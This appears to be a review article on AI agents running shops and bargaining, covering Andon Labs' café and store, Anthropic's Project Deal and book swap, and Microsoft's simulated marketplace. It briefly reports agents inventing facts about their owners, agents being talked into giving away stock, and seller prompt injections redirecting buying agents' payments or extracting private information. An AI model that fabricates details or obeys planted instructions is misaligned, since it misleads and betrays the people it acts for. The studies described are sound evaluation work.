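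Sales had been higher in the spring. If the first $5,700 took a month to earn, the café was taking in about $190 a day, or 24 purchases at the same assumed $8. Much of that business probably came from curiosity, helped by press coverage. An agent's token costs may not fall when customers stop coming, because it still reads its messages, plans shifts and orders supplies. A quiet café therefore spends more on AI for each cup it sells. Calling the model less often on slow days would save money, as would using simpler software for routine orders.

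The café was still open six months after its budget fell below $5,000, although it was not making a profit. Andon Labs must therefore have put in more money or paid some of the costs separately, whereas an ordinary owner might have closed the café.

### Who made the decisions

Andon Labs' founders, its clerks and visiting reporters disagree about how far these businesses run themselves. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Petersson's claim that the businesses have no human "decision-makers". *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, goes further. It describes "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that people in the loop provide "a mirage". Some press descriptions are just as sweeping. A caption in Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) calls the café "entirely run by an AI chatbot", with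 a barista who follows orders.

According to its own post, Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals and changes to employees' schedules without prior human approval. It reported a broken checkout tool to "the Board", which also hears from it about missing tools and questions of strategy. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, especially from a company whose office agents had invented colleagues and software. Still, the division of responsibility Luna describes is plausible, because nobody at Andon Labs would want to review every small order.

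Carson, however, told *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that "has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also asked him several times to pick up an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster in photographs. Carson still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility over time off.

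SFGate's reporter wrote that people have to "rubber stamp" whatever Luna decides and that the experiment is not set up to produce proper results. Barmann thought that Andon Labs had led Luna to the dismissal and that the store was mainly marketing for the company.

These accounts are partly compatible because they describe different stages of a decision: proposing an action, approving it if required, and carrying it out. A person who rubber-stamps an order approves it without deciding anything, so SFGate's complaint is consistent with Petersson's claim about decision-makers. The complaint does conflict with Luna's statement that nobody approved certain orders, but both could be true of different months, since SFGate visited about five months after Luna's post.

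| Matter | Who proposed or chose | What other people did |
|---|---|---|
| Lease, starting budget and profit goal | Andon Labs | Luna had no part in it |
| Routine stock orders | Luna | No prior approval, according to Luna; a rubber stamp, according to SFGate |
| Selling without price tags | Luna | Clerks overrode it |
| Price levels | Luna | Clerks wrote the tags |
| Terms for local artists | Luna | Carson made the introductions |
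| Dismissal of the late employee | Luna, after Andon Labs raised the matter | Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out |

Petersson's claim is most accurate for stock and price levels. It doesn't fit the dismissal, because Andon Labs chose the timing, directed Luna to the relevant rules and kept the final decision for itself. KQED's summary that an AI "fired a human for the first time" leaves out most of this. The company had sound reasons to intervene, and it said at the launch that nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgment alone. But an owner who expects a manager agent to deal with a late employee unaided would have waited longer than Andon Labs did.

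The clerks' discretion also affects what an owner can learn about the agent from the store's results. The store did better than it would have with perfectly obedient staff when clerks added price tags, and worse when an employee ignored Luna's refusal of a snack run. Someone in Carson's place who did exactly what Luna asked might have lost sales while the floor was unattended, and would have damaged an electrical cover.

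Andon Labs holds the store's lease, employs its staff and takes its losses, although the store's website calls it San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and signs its motto "Luna, Owner". Luna also writes in its post that it owns the outcomes and that if the store failed, the failure would be its own. It told Sherwood News that its incentive was to make the store successful, but it also said that it had no pay or equity, which means it loses no money when a candle order goes wrong.

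Andon Labs may also be getting something it values more than profit. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company's founders said they did not plan a worldwide chain of AI-run shops. They think such businesses are coming anyway and want to be the first to run them, while "monitoring every interaction" and measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have. The store also brought publicity, including the front page of the *New York Times*, according to its website. For a small research company, $40,000 could be a reasonable price for what it learns and the publicity. Luna's narrower instruction, however, was to make a profit, which it had not done.

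### Other people's businesses

In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the software behind its businesses, to outsiders. Pion gives persistent agents access to email, telephone, banking, a web browser and secure computers, so that a customer can hand over a whole business to them. Andon Labs describes it as "designed to run any company fully autonomously", according to Slashdot. Pion began as a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs says it wants to see many more real-world experiments than it could run itself.

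No results from an outside business on Pion appear to have been published by early December. They would be valuable because those owners would differ from Andon Labs. Andon Labs can learn from a shelf of useless purchases, and even benefit from the press coverage, but a florist who hands over the accounts wants to sell flowers. Andon Labs' staff also noticed when Luna had forgotten its attendance policy, and knew the system well enough to tell it to look for the policy. An ordinary owner might not discover the problem until they found the shop locked.

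Even then, a few success stories would be poor evidence, since owners whose agents did well have more reason to talk. Andon Labs could correct for this by reporting the revenue, AI costs and money left for every business that joins, including those that close, as it already does for Luna. It would also need to record how often a person overruled the agent, which the screen in Andon Market does not show.

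## Project Deal, a randomised experiment with employees' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long market for employees' belongings at its San Francisco office. It held four parallel runs of the market and, in two of them, randomly assigned which employees' agents got the stronger model. This came closer to comparing models under the same conditions than Andon Market did. Nobody repeated Andon Market with the same clerks and customers but a different model, so it is unknown how much of its loss a better model would have avoided.

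### Four markets for the same belongings

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each had $100 to spend. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned from sales, minus what they had spent. Someone who sold a bicycle for $65 and bought $40 worth of books would have received $125.

Participants gave interviews of under ten minutes, which became their agents' system prompts. They named their prices and asked for very different styles of bargaining. Brian wanted his agent to bargain hard and open with low offers. Mark was trading with coworkers and wanted to come across as nice. Rowan asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. An agent that pressed Mark's colleagues for another $5 would have gone against his wishes, so a better price does not always mean that an agent followed its owner's wishes more closely.

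Software then gave the agents turns in random order in a Slack channel, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and never checked with their owners, even before agreeing to a sale. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

| Market | Model representing each person | Visible on Slack | Goods exchanged |
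|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. Participants didn't know which market counted until they had answered a survey about all four. In market A, which had more than 500 listed items, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners then met to hand over the goods.

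Everyone in market A had Opus, so no one actually gave up a possession at a price Haiku had agreed, and the weaker model cost nobody any money. The comparison between the models comes entirely from markets whose deals Anthropic did not honour. This probably made little difference to the bargaining, since the owners had given their instructions before knowing which market was real.

### What random assignment adds

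So much changed at once in Anthropic's office shop that it was unclear what had improved its results. Letting participants in Project Deal choose their own model would have created a similar problem, because people with more desirable belongings might have chosen Opus more often. Assigning models at random removes any such link between the person and the model.

Anthropic also compared each participant with themselves. Its estimate of the effect on the number of deals has this form:

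deals = *a* + *b* × *m*

Here *m* is 1 if the person had Opus in that market and 0 if they had Haiku. The term *a* differs for each person and covers everything about them that stayed the same, such as their belongings and instructions. The effect of having Opus instead of Haiku is *b*. Someone who made four deals with Haiku and six with Opus contributes a difference of two deals, however attractive their belongings were. People who had the same model in both mixed markets contribute nothing to the estimate of *b*, so it depends on the at least 28 people who switched.

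Opus users made 2.07 more deals on average (*p* = 0.001, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about once in a thousand tries if the model made no difference). That is a large increase, since the average participant took part in about 5.7 deals per market. The agents completed 782 deals across the four markets, and each deal involved two people.

Giving everyone Opus would not necessarily produce two more deals per person. The agents were competing for the same goods, and once an Opus agent had bought a bicycle, no Haiku agent could buy it, so some of the extra deals probably came at the expense of Haiku users. Market A, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the average of about 199 in the other three markets. The comparison is rough because one of those three was also all Opus, but it gives no sign that better agents increased the total number of deals.

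Most of the extra deals also seem to have been purchases. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). With about eight items per person, that is roughly half an extra sale each, so the remaining one and a half or so extra deals were purchases. Buying more is good for owners who want the goods, but it also spends their money. The number of deals is therefore a weaker measure of fidelity than the prices.

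### A few dollars per deal

For the same item, Opus received $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller (*p* = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (*p* = 0.015). The median price across all four markets was $12.00 and the mean was $20.05. The seller's advantage was 22% of the median price and 13% of the mean, and the buyer's advantage was 20% of the median and 12% of the mean.

Both estimates come from a single equation, in which each item has its own base price and the models representing the buyer and seller raise or lower it. The equation gives the following price differences from a deal between two Haiku agents for the same item in the same market.

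| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $0.00 |
| Opus | Opus | +$0.23 |
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 |

An owner whose agent runs on Opus gets a better price against a weaker model, but loses most of that advantage when the other side also uses Opus. If this holds in larger markets, people may feel they have to pay for the best model to avoid falling behind. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that economies of AI agents could worsen inequality, and Project Deal gives a dollar estimate of one way this might happen. The estimate doesn't deduct the cost of tokens, which would matter to an owner who pays more for Opus and gains $2.68 on a sale. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

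A narrower check supports the price effect. Among the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more per item on average (*p* = 0.011). The evidence on prices is still a little weaker than the evidence on the number of deals, because Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not who traded with whom. Opus may have obtained higher prices partly by finding keener buyers, which would benefit the owner just as much but would mean the estimates overstate its skill at bargaining.

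The best-known example is a folding bicycle, about ten years old and in need of repair. Haiku sold it for $38 in one market, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. Anthropic published part of the negotiation for the $65 sale, which took place in an all-Opus market. The agent for the buyer, Rowan, spoke as a cowboy and began by saying it had up to $100 for a bike. The seller's agent asked for around $75 but was open to discussion. Rowan's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65.

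Neither agent bargained very shrewdly. The buyer's agent revealed its budget before it had seen a bike, though this did less harm than usual because everyone knew that participants had $100. The seller's agent signalled that it would accept less before anyone asked it to. The $27 gap between the two sales is about ten times the average effect for a seller, so the model usually makes much less difference than this.

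In another case, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. Most of the $30 difference was already in the asking prices.

### Why an owner may not notice a worse agent

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's set of purchases and sales and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

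An owner usually judges a deal against a limit they had in mind. Suppose the owner of an old bicycle would accept as little as $30. Selling it for $38 brings $8 more than that, and selling it for $65 brings $35 more, over four times the gain. Both prices beat the limit, so the owner could consider either sale a success. Missed deals are even harder to spot than poor ones, because an unsold item looks the same whether the agent failed to sell it or nobody wanted it.

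Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, an essay on markets in which agents deal with one another, similarly attributes the survey results to participants seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. This describes ordinary use of an agent well, but it doesn't quite fit the experiment, because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before asking them to rank the outcomes. They had far more information than a normal owner would, and 11 of the 28 still preferred what Haiku had done.

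The differences may have been too small to outweigh participants' other reasons for preferring a result. At about $2.50 per deal, a participant with an average number of deals would have lost around $14 by having Haiku, not counting the deals that never happened. A book they really wanted, or a lamp they were glad to be rid of, could easily have mattered more. Some of those who preferred Haiku's results may therefore have been right, given what they cared about.

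The survey was also too small to show that people can't tell the difference. For the result to be statistically significant, at least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus. Even if 70% of all people preferred Opus's results, a sample of 28 would reach that number only about half the time. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.217 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.378), which is compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to an advantage of about 0.7 points for Opus.

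The fairness ratings do not measure how well an agent did its job. Both $38 and $65 may be fair prices for an old bicycle, so a seller who considers $38 fair may still have missed a better price. An average near 4 can also hide a mix of deals that favoured the buyer and deals that favoured the seller. The ratings do suggest that people would be unlikely to complain about a weak agent, so an owner who relied on complaints to find bad agents would miss many of them.

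Participants were broadly happy with the service, and 46% said they would pay for something like it. Haiku's customers were roughly as satisfied as Opus's, so satisfaction ratings would be a poor way for customers or regulators to judge which agent gets better deals. Running both models on the same goods and comparing the prices, as Anthropic did, is more reliable.

### Instructions to bargain hard

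Some participants told their agents to be aggressive, but this had no statistically significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers fetched about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than others, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

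The table below shows roughly which effects are consistent with the data. The ranges are calculated from the published *p*-values, assuming that the estimates are approximately normally distributed.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | *p* | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Sale price, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
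| Price paid as a buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved a buyer as much as $3.30, more than the $2.45 saved by having Opus. They could also have earned a seller about as much as Opus did. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but also with both mattering about equally. The seller's estimate is the hardest to interpret, because Anthropic describes it as coming from a regression on the share of the gap between asking price and minimum price that the agent captured, which would not normally give a result in dollars.

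Employees chose their own instructions, so this part of the study was not randomised. Those who wanted hard bargaining may have differed from the others in what they owned or how badly they wanted to sell it. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and decide which employees had asked for aggressive bargaining, and Claude probably made some errors.

Adjusting for the asking price may also remove part of the effect of aggressive selling, since opening high is itself a bargaining tactic, and the ruby example shows how much an opening price can matter. The adjustment is right if aggressive sellers asked for more because their goods were better, but if they asked for more for the same goods, some of the extra $6 came from hard bargaining.

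The agents could follow instructions about style. Rowan's agent spoke like a cowboy throughout, including when selling a toy dog. But imitating a way of speaking is easier than judging when to hold out for more. Anthropic notes a tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform.

Research on simulated bargaining also gives mixed evidence on how much the model matters. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation of a year in online retail, the share of the available bargaining range that agents kept for themselves varied by 0.204 between models, but only by 0.051 between six types of supplier. However, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its performance, so Opus's advantage over Haiku doesn't mean that the largest model will be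 the best negotiator.

### A second snowboard

One employee arrived at the exchange to find that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well but apparently didn't know that he had one. It would have avoided the mistake by asking him to approve the purchase, but not by bargaining better.

Another agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a gift for itself. Its owner, Mikaela, had told it to buy itself a gift for under $5, so it was following her instructions when it spent her money on itself. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf.

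In a third case, an employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent took an interest. During their long exchange, one agent apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home and had acquired a "conversation-starting chair situation". Claude had made these details up. Anthropic suspects that it was acting like a person chatting online instead of an agent speaking for one. The owners did meet for the outing, and the invention seems to have done no harm. But the agent had told a colleague false things about its owner, and in a sale, a similar invention about an item's age or condition could mislead the buyer. The agent also made up these details unprompted, unlike Andon Labs' office agents, which had invented facts to please whoever was questioning them.

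### The book swap of September 2026

The closest thing to a replication is Anthropic's own *Project Swap* (2026), which describes a more controlled market in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Claude talked to each employee for about five minutes about their reading, and their agents then traded the books with one another. Participants also ranked ten of the books, so Anthropic could score the agents on something other than price.

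Given any two of those books, an agent correctly guessed its owner's preference 61% of the time, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. An agent this unsure of its owner's taste can bargain perfectly and still get the wrong book. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and much less because they traded badly, which fits the example of the duplicate snowboard.

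Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model made more difference than the instructions. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because the researchers set the instructions themselves, rather than leaving them to each owner. However, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better than others, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. An effect of that size would have been easy to miss among Project Deal's 69 participants.

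The same article reports that some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone in the experiment would get a book. Whether this was disloyal depends on what the owners wanted. The event was meant to give everyone a book they would enjoy, and an employee like Mark might have approved. An owner who had asked only for the best available book could reasonably have objected, because the agent gave up part of the owner's benefit to help strangers.

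### Colleagues, small sums and no adversaries

Project Deal put agents in an unusually friendly market. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to let Claude trade their possessions, and they would see one another at work the next day. The company also gave them the money they traded with. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and that companies trading for profit would have different incentives.

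Both sides also used Claude, which may have made agreement easier. In the simulated negotiations in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, models generally reached agreement more often with models from the same series. If Claude traded with agents from several other developers, there might be fewer deals and possibly a different gap between Opus and Haiku.

Two agents can split the difference, as they did over the bicycle, only when both are willing to change their price, and a stubborn opponent can prevent a deal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buying agents against a simulated seller designed to be unyielding. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, reached a deal in 6.64% of cases, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to negotiate reached one in 40.04%. GPT-5.4 never exceeded its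 budget in this test.

Opponents may also cheat. According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one of them, an agent tried to extract private information from its counterpart through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message to try to get the other model to follow them. A seller's agent that revealed its owner's minimum price would lose most of its bargaining power. Project Deal didn't measure how well Opus or Haiku would resist such an attack, and the better bargainer may not be better at protecting private information.

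The experiment therefore supports a causal claim about two models in a cooperative market, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be elsewhere. The gap could be larger where weak agents are easier to exploit, or smaller where sellers stick to fixed prices and leave little to negotiate. Four months after the results of Project Deal came out, Anthropic wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that it was still very uncertain about how agents would deal with one another at scale.

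Anthropic has since begun asking law firms how lawyers bargain for a client. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. It has explored having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules.

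## Microsoft's simulated marketplace of buying and selling agents

Magentic Marketplace, a simulation that Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft released in October 2025, has a known best result because software generated its customers, businesses and prices. Project Deal showed that one model got better prices than another, but to measure how close either came to the best possible result, Anthropic would have had to know what every item was worth to every employee. Magentic Marketplace mainly tests agents that buy, so the owner is the customer.

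### From search to payment

The main runs have 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or home-repair contractors. Each customer and business has its own agent. The agents connect to a central program that keeps the catalogue, passes on messages and handles simulated payments.

A purchase begins when a customer's agent receives a request in ordinary language, such as one for a Crispy Flautas Plate at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent writes a search query, and the program returns the names and descriptions of restaurants. A description may not mention outdoor seating, so the agent has to message restaurants to ask. Each restaurant's agent has information on the restaurant's menu, prices and amenities. It answers questions and can send a proposal that lists dishes, quantities and prices. The customer's agent buys by paying for one of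 the proposals.

The restaurants' agents have no information about customers' budgets or preferences, and they have to wait for a customer's agent to contact them. At first, the customers' agents have no information about which restaurants can meet a request or at what price.

To create the data, a program sets an average price for each dish and varies the price between restaurants. Every customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. For each customer, the program creates several restaurants that serve the requested dishes as well as others the customer didn't request. Only some of these restaurants have the right amenities. A language model then writes the requests, names and descriptions.

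### Utility and welfare

Bansal and colleagues score each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the requested items, so a customer who pays the average price gains as much as the restaurant receives. Total welfare is the sum of customers' utilities over all completed purchases, and excludes what the businesses earn.

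A hypothetical customer wants a plate of flautas and live music. The dish costs $11 on average, so its value to the customer is $22. Three restaurants serve it.

| Restaurant | Price | Live music | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9 | No | $22 × 0 − $9 = −$9 |
| B | $10 | Yes | $22 × 1 − $10 = $12 |
| C | $12 | Yes | $22 × 1 − $12 = $10 |

If the agent picks B and a second customer's agent earns a utility of $15, total welfare is $27. An agent that buys nothing earns a utility of zero, which is more than it would earn by buying from A.

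Choosing C over B costs this customer $2, but choosing A over B costs $21. An agent's score therefore depends much more on checking the requirements than on finding the lowest price. The all-or-nothing rule also exaggerates how bad some mistakes are, since most people would get some pleasure from a $9 plate of flautas without a band.

The researchers compared the agents with four simple rules that don't use a language model. Each rule uses different information, and the last gives the best possible result.

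| Rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Pick at random among restaurants with the right dishes | $4.33 on average |
| Pick the cheapest of those restaurants, ignoring amenities | −$9 |
| Pick at random among restaurants with the right dishes and amenities | $11 on average |
| Pick the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and amenities | $12 |

### Ideal and realistic search

In the ideal condition, the customer's agent received the three best-matching businesses and only had to question them and choose. In the realistic condition, it had to write its own query and page through results ten at a time. The program found these results by matching words in the query to menu items. The researchers ran every setting five times.

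Even with realistic search, all six commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) did better than the first two rules. Neither rule takes amenities into account, so the agents were evidently finding out about amenities and using what they learned.

With ideal search, GPT-4.1 came very close to the optimum. It is unclear which other models did best, because the paper also names Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the summary that Bansal and colleagues published on Microsoft's website instead names GPT-5 and the two Claude models. In both accounts, good search helped a great deal.

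OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b beat GPT-4o at choosing restaurants under both conditions, but the open models generally did much worse once they had to search for themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3-14b did badly throughout. It stopped before paying, bought from several businesses without apparent criteria, or criticized its own wrong actions while carrying them out.

### More choices, worse purchases

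A person looking for dinner might read five menus, while an agent could in principle question a hundred restaurants. The researchers tested whether searching more widely helps by raising the limit on search results from 3 to 100, and welfare fell for every model.

The table gives approximate totals for the restaurant market, where the optimum was about $2,200.

| Model | Up to 3 results | Up to 100 results | Change |
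|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | −6% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | −8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | −21% |
| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 | −45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | −67% |

The text of Microsoft's summary gives GPT-5's final total as $1,400, but its chart shows about $1,100, which fits the 44% drop in the paper. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal settings.

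Claude Sonnet 4's total, divided among the market's 100 customers, is $18 each with a short list of results and $6 each with a long one. Customers would have been better off if the agent had ignored every result after the third.

Most models didn't use the longer list of results to explore more widely. Claude Sonnet 4 sent roughly 10 to 15 messages per customer regardless of how many results it received, and often wrote to businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from about five messages to more than 110 but bought worse meals. GPT-4.1 contacted few businesses but seems to have guessed well which to try.

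The researchers suggest that conversations with unsuitable restaurants both fill the agent's context window and make it more likely that an early proposal will be a poor one. A poor early proposal would do little harm if the agent waited to compare offers, but it usually doesn't.

### Taking the first proposal

In a separate test, customers' agents could receive proposals from three businesses. Every model that completed purchases strongly favored whichever proposal arrived first. Microsoft's chart gives these rates:

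| Model | Took the first proposal | Took the second | Took the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. GPT-4.1 fell below that range, choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 purchases. Even so, choosing the first proposal 14 times out of 15 is far more than the five times expected from random choice.

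Bansal and colleagues describe this as an advantage for speed over quality, but the test may not have varied quality. In a companion test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, the agents lost nothing by taking the first proposal and saved their owners time. The test would then show a habit that does harm only when the offers differ, as they do in the main market.

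Suppose three suitable restaurants offer a meal worth $22 to the customer for $10, $12 and $14. The utilities are $12, $10 and $8. Suppose also that the agent takes the first proposal with probability *q* and otherwise waits and picks the best. If the proposals arrive in random order, then:

expected utility = *q* × average utility + (1 − *q*) × best utility

With *q* = 0.9, the expected utility is 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $12 = $10.20, which is $1.80 less than the customer would get from an agent that always waits. If the most expensive restaurant always answers first, the expected utility is 0.9 × $8 + 0.1 × $12 = $8.40, which is $3.60 less than with an agent that always waits.

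Sellers could make this worse once they noticed the habit. A restaurant that always answers first has little reason to charge less than its rivals, because the agent rarely looks at their prices. If the agent accepts anything that leaves its customer slightly better off, the restaurant could charge $21 for a meal worth $22 to the customer. It would also gain more from answering faster than from improving its food. The simulation did not measure this effect, because its businesses did not learn from earlier sales.

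As in Project Deal, the customer would probably not notice the loss, because the cheaper proposals may still be unread. A marketplace could remove much of the advantage of speed by collecting proposals for a minute and delivering them together in random order.

The order of search results mattered less than the order of proposals, at least for the stronger models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose identical businesses about equally often regardless of position, while Qwen3-4b picked the third-listed restaurant 57.1% of the time. But *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested shopping agents on screenshots of a mock online store and found that a product's position still had an economically meaningful effect when the prompt included an instruction to ignore it.

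### False claims and hidden instructions

The researchers also tested whether a business could win customers by lying in its catalogue description, comparing an honest description with five manipulative ones. One invented credentials such as a mention in the Michelin Guide, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two were prompt injections (planted instructions), the stronger of which combined a fake emergency with invented scandals about competitors.

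Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, but sent some payments to the dishonest restaurant under the stronger prompt injection. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b were very vulnerable to prompt injection, which often redirected all their payments. The two small open models also paid dishonest businesses more when the businesses made false claims about credentials or popularity. The paper groups GPT-4.1 with the resistant models, but a caption in Microsoft's summary calls it significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

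An agent that obeys an instruction planted by a seller is no longer working for its customer, at least for that purchase. A false credential is a different problem, because many customers would want their agent to consider a real Michelin Guide listing, and the agents had no independent guide to check. The best response is to give unverified praise little weight, which protects customers from false claims but also undervalues restaurants whose claims are true.

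The share of payments that a lie attracts also doesn't show how much a customer would overpay because of it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices, so they looked equally strong. But the price increases needed to cancel them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

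Some of the wording Buecheler and colleagues tested added no information. Telling the model that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product had one of the largest effects, even though the rival product's description gave the same rate by saying that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. A customer gains nothing by paying more for a product described the first way. Most of the models were older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the size of the effects may have changed.

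The marketplace tests were also limited because the deceptive text was fixed in advance and placed in a description. The journalists who persuaded Claudius to give away its stock, by contrast, could try different arguments over more than a hundred messages. A model that ignores a fake award might still give in to a seller who keeps inventing reasons for a higher price.

### What invented customers can and cannot show

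In Project Deal, nobody could say for certain whether the participants who preferred the weaker model's results were right. In the simulated marketplace, Bansal and colleagues know what each customer wants and what every restaurant charges, so they can calculate that Claude Sonnet 4 lost the average customer $12 when the list grew longer. They can also repeat the simulation with another model or a different search limit.

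The simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. Their requests state everything they care about, and they never change their minds after seeing the menu. In Anthropic's book swap, agents' ignorance of their owners' tastes did more damage than bad trading. The simulation leaves out that problem, so an agent with a near-optimal score might still order the wrong dinner for a real person. No real money is at stake either, so no business owner has a financial reason to invent tricks the researchers didn't think of.

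Simulated people can also differ measurably from real ones. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, had a language model play customers in a car rental market. The model read the terms on 82.5% of days, while in field studies 0.1% to 1% of shoppers open a licence agreement. It still cancelled an unwanted extra in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel raised that to 97%.

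Huang and Xiao also let sellers adapt, which Magentic Marketplace does not. In 30 simulated markets, assistants saved their users $13.70 per day when sellers kept their prices and fees fixed. When sellers could respond, they raised the daily rate and cut their fees, which reduced the saving by about 36%, to $8.70. Customers without assistants paid $0.38 more per day on average, too little to distinguish from no change. A study with fixed sellers, such as Microsoft's, may therefore overstate how much a good buying agent saves its owner in the long run.

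### Bargaining with 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Magentic Marketplace with 2026 models. The closest successor is Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026, which tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash along with the older GPT-4.1. A buying agent negotiates with a single seller, always played by Gemini 3 Flash, for up to ten rounds. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. The score is the share of the gap between them that the buyer keeps:

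score = (buyer's maximum − price) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a deal at $98 scores 2/40, or 0.05. Splitting the difference at $80 scores 0.5.

Deals nearly always closed, but all the models scored close to zero on price. A second measure compares each of the agent's decisions with what a competent negotiator would have done, such as gathering information first and making a counter-offer. GPT-4.1 failed on both measures in 95% of tasks. The three newer models mostly followed a sensible procedure but still got a poor price in roughly 90% of tasks.

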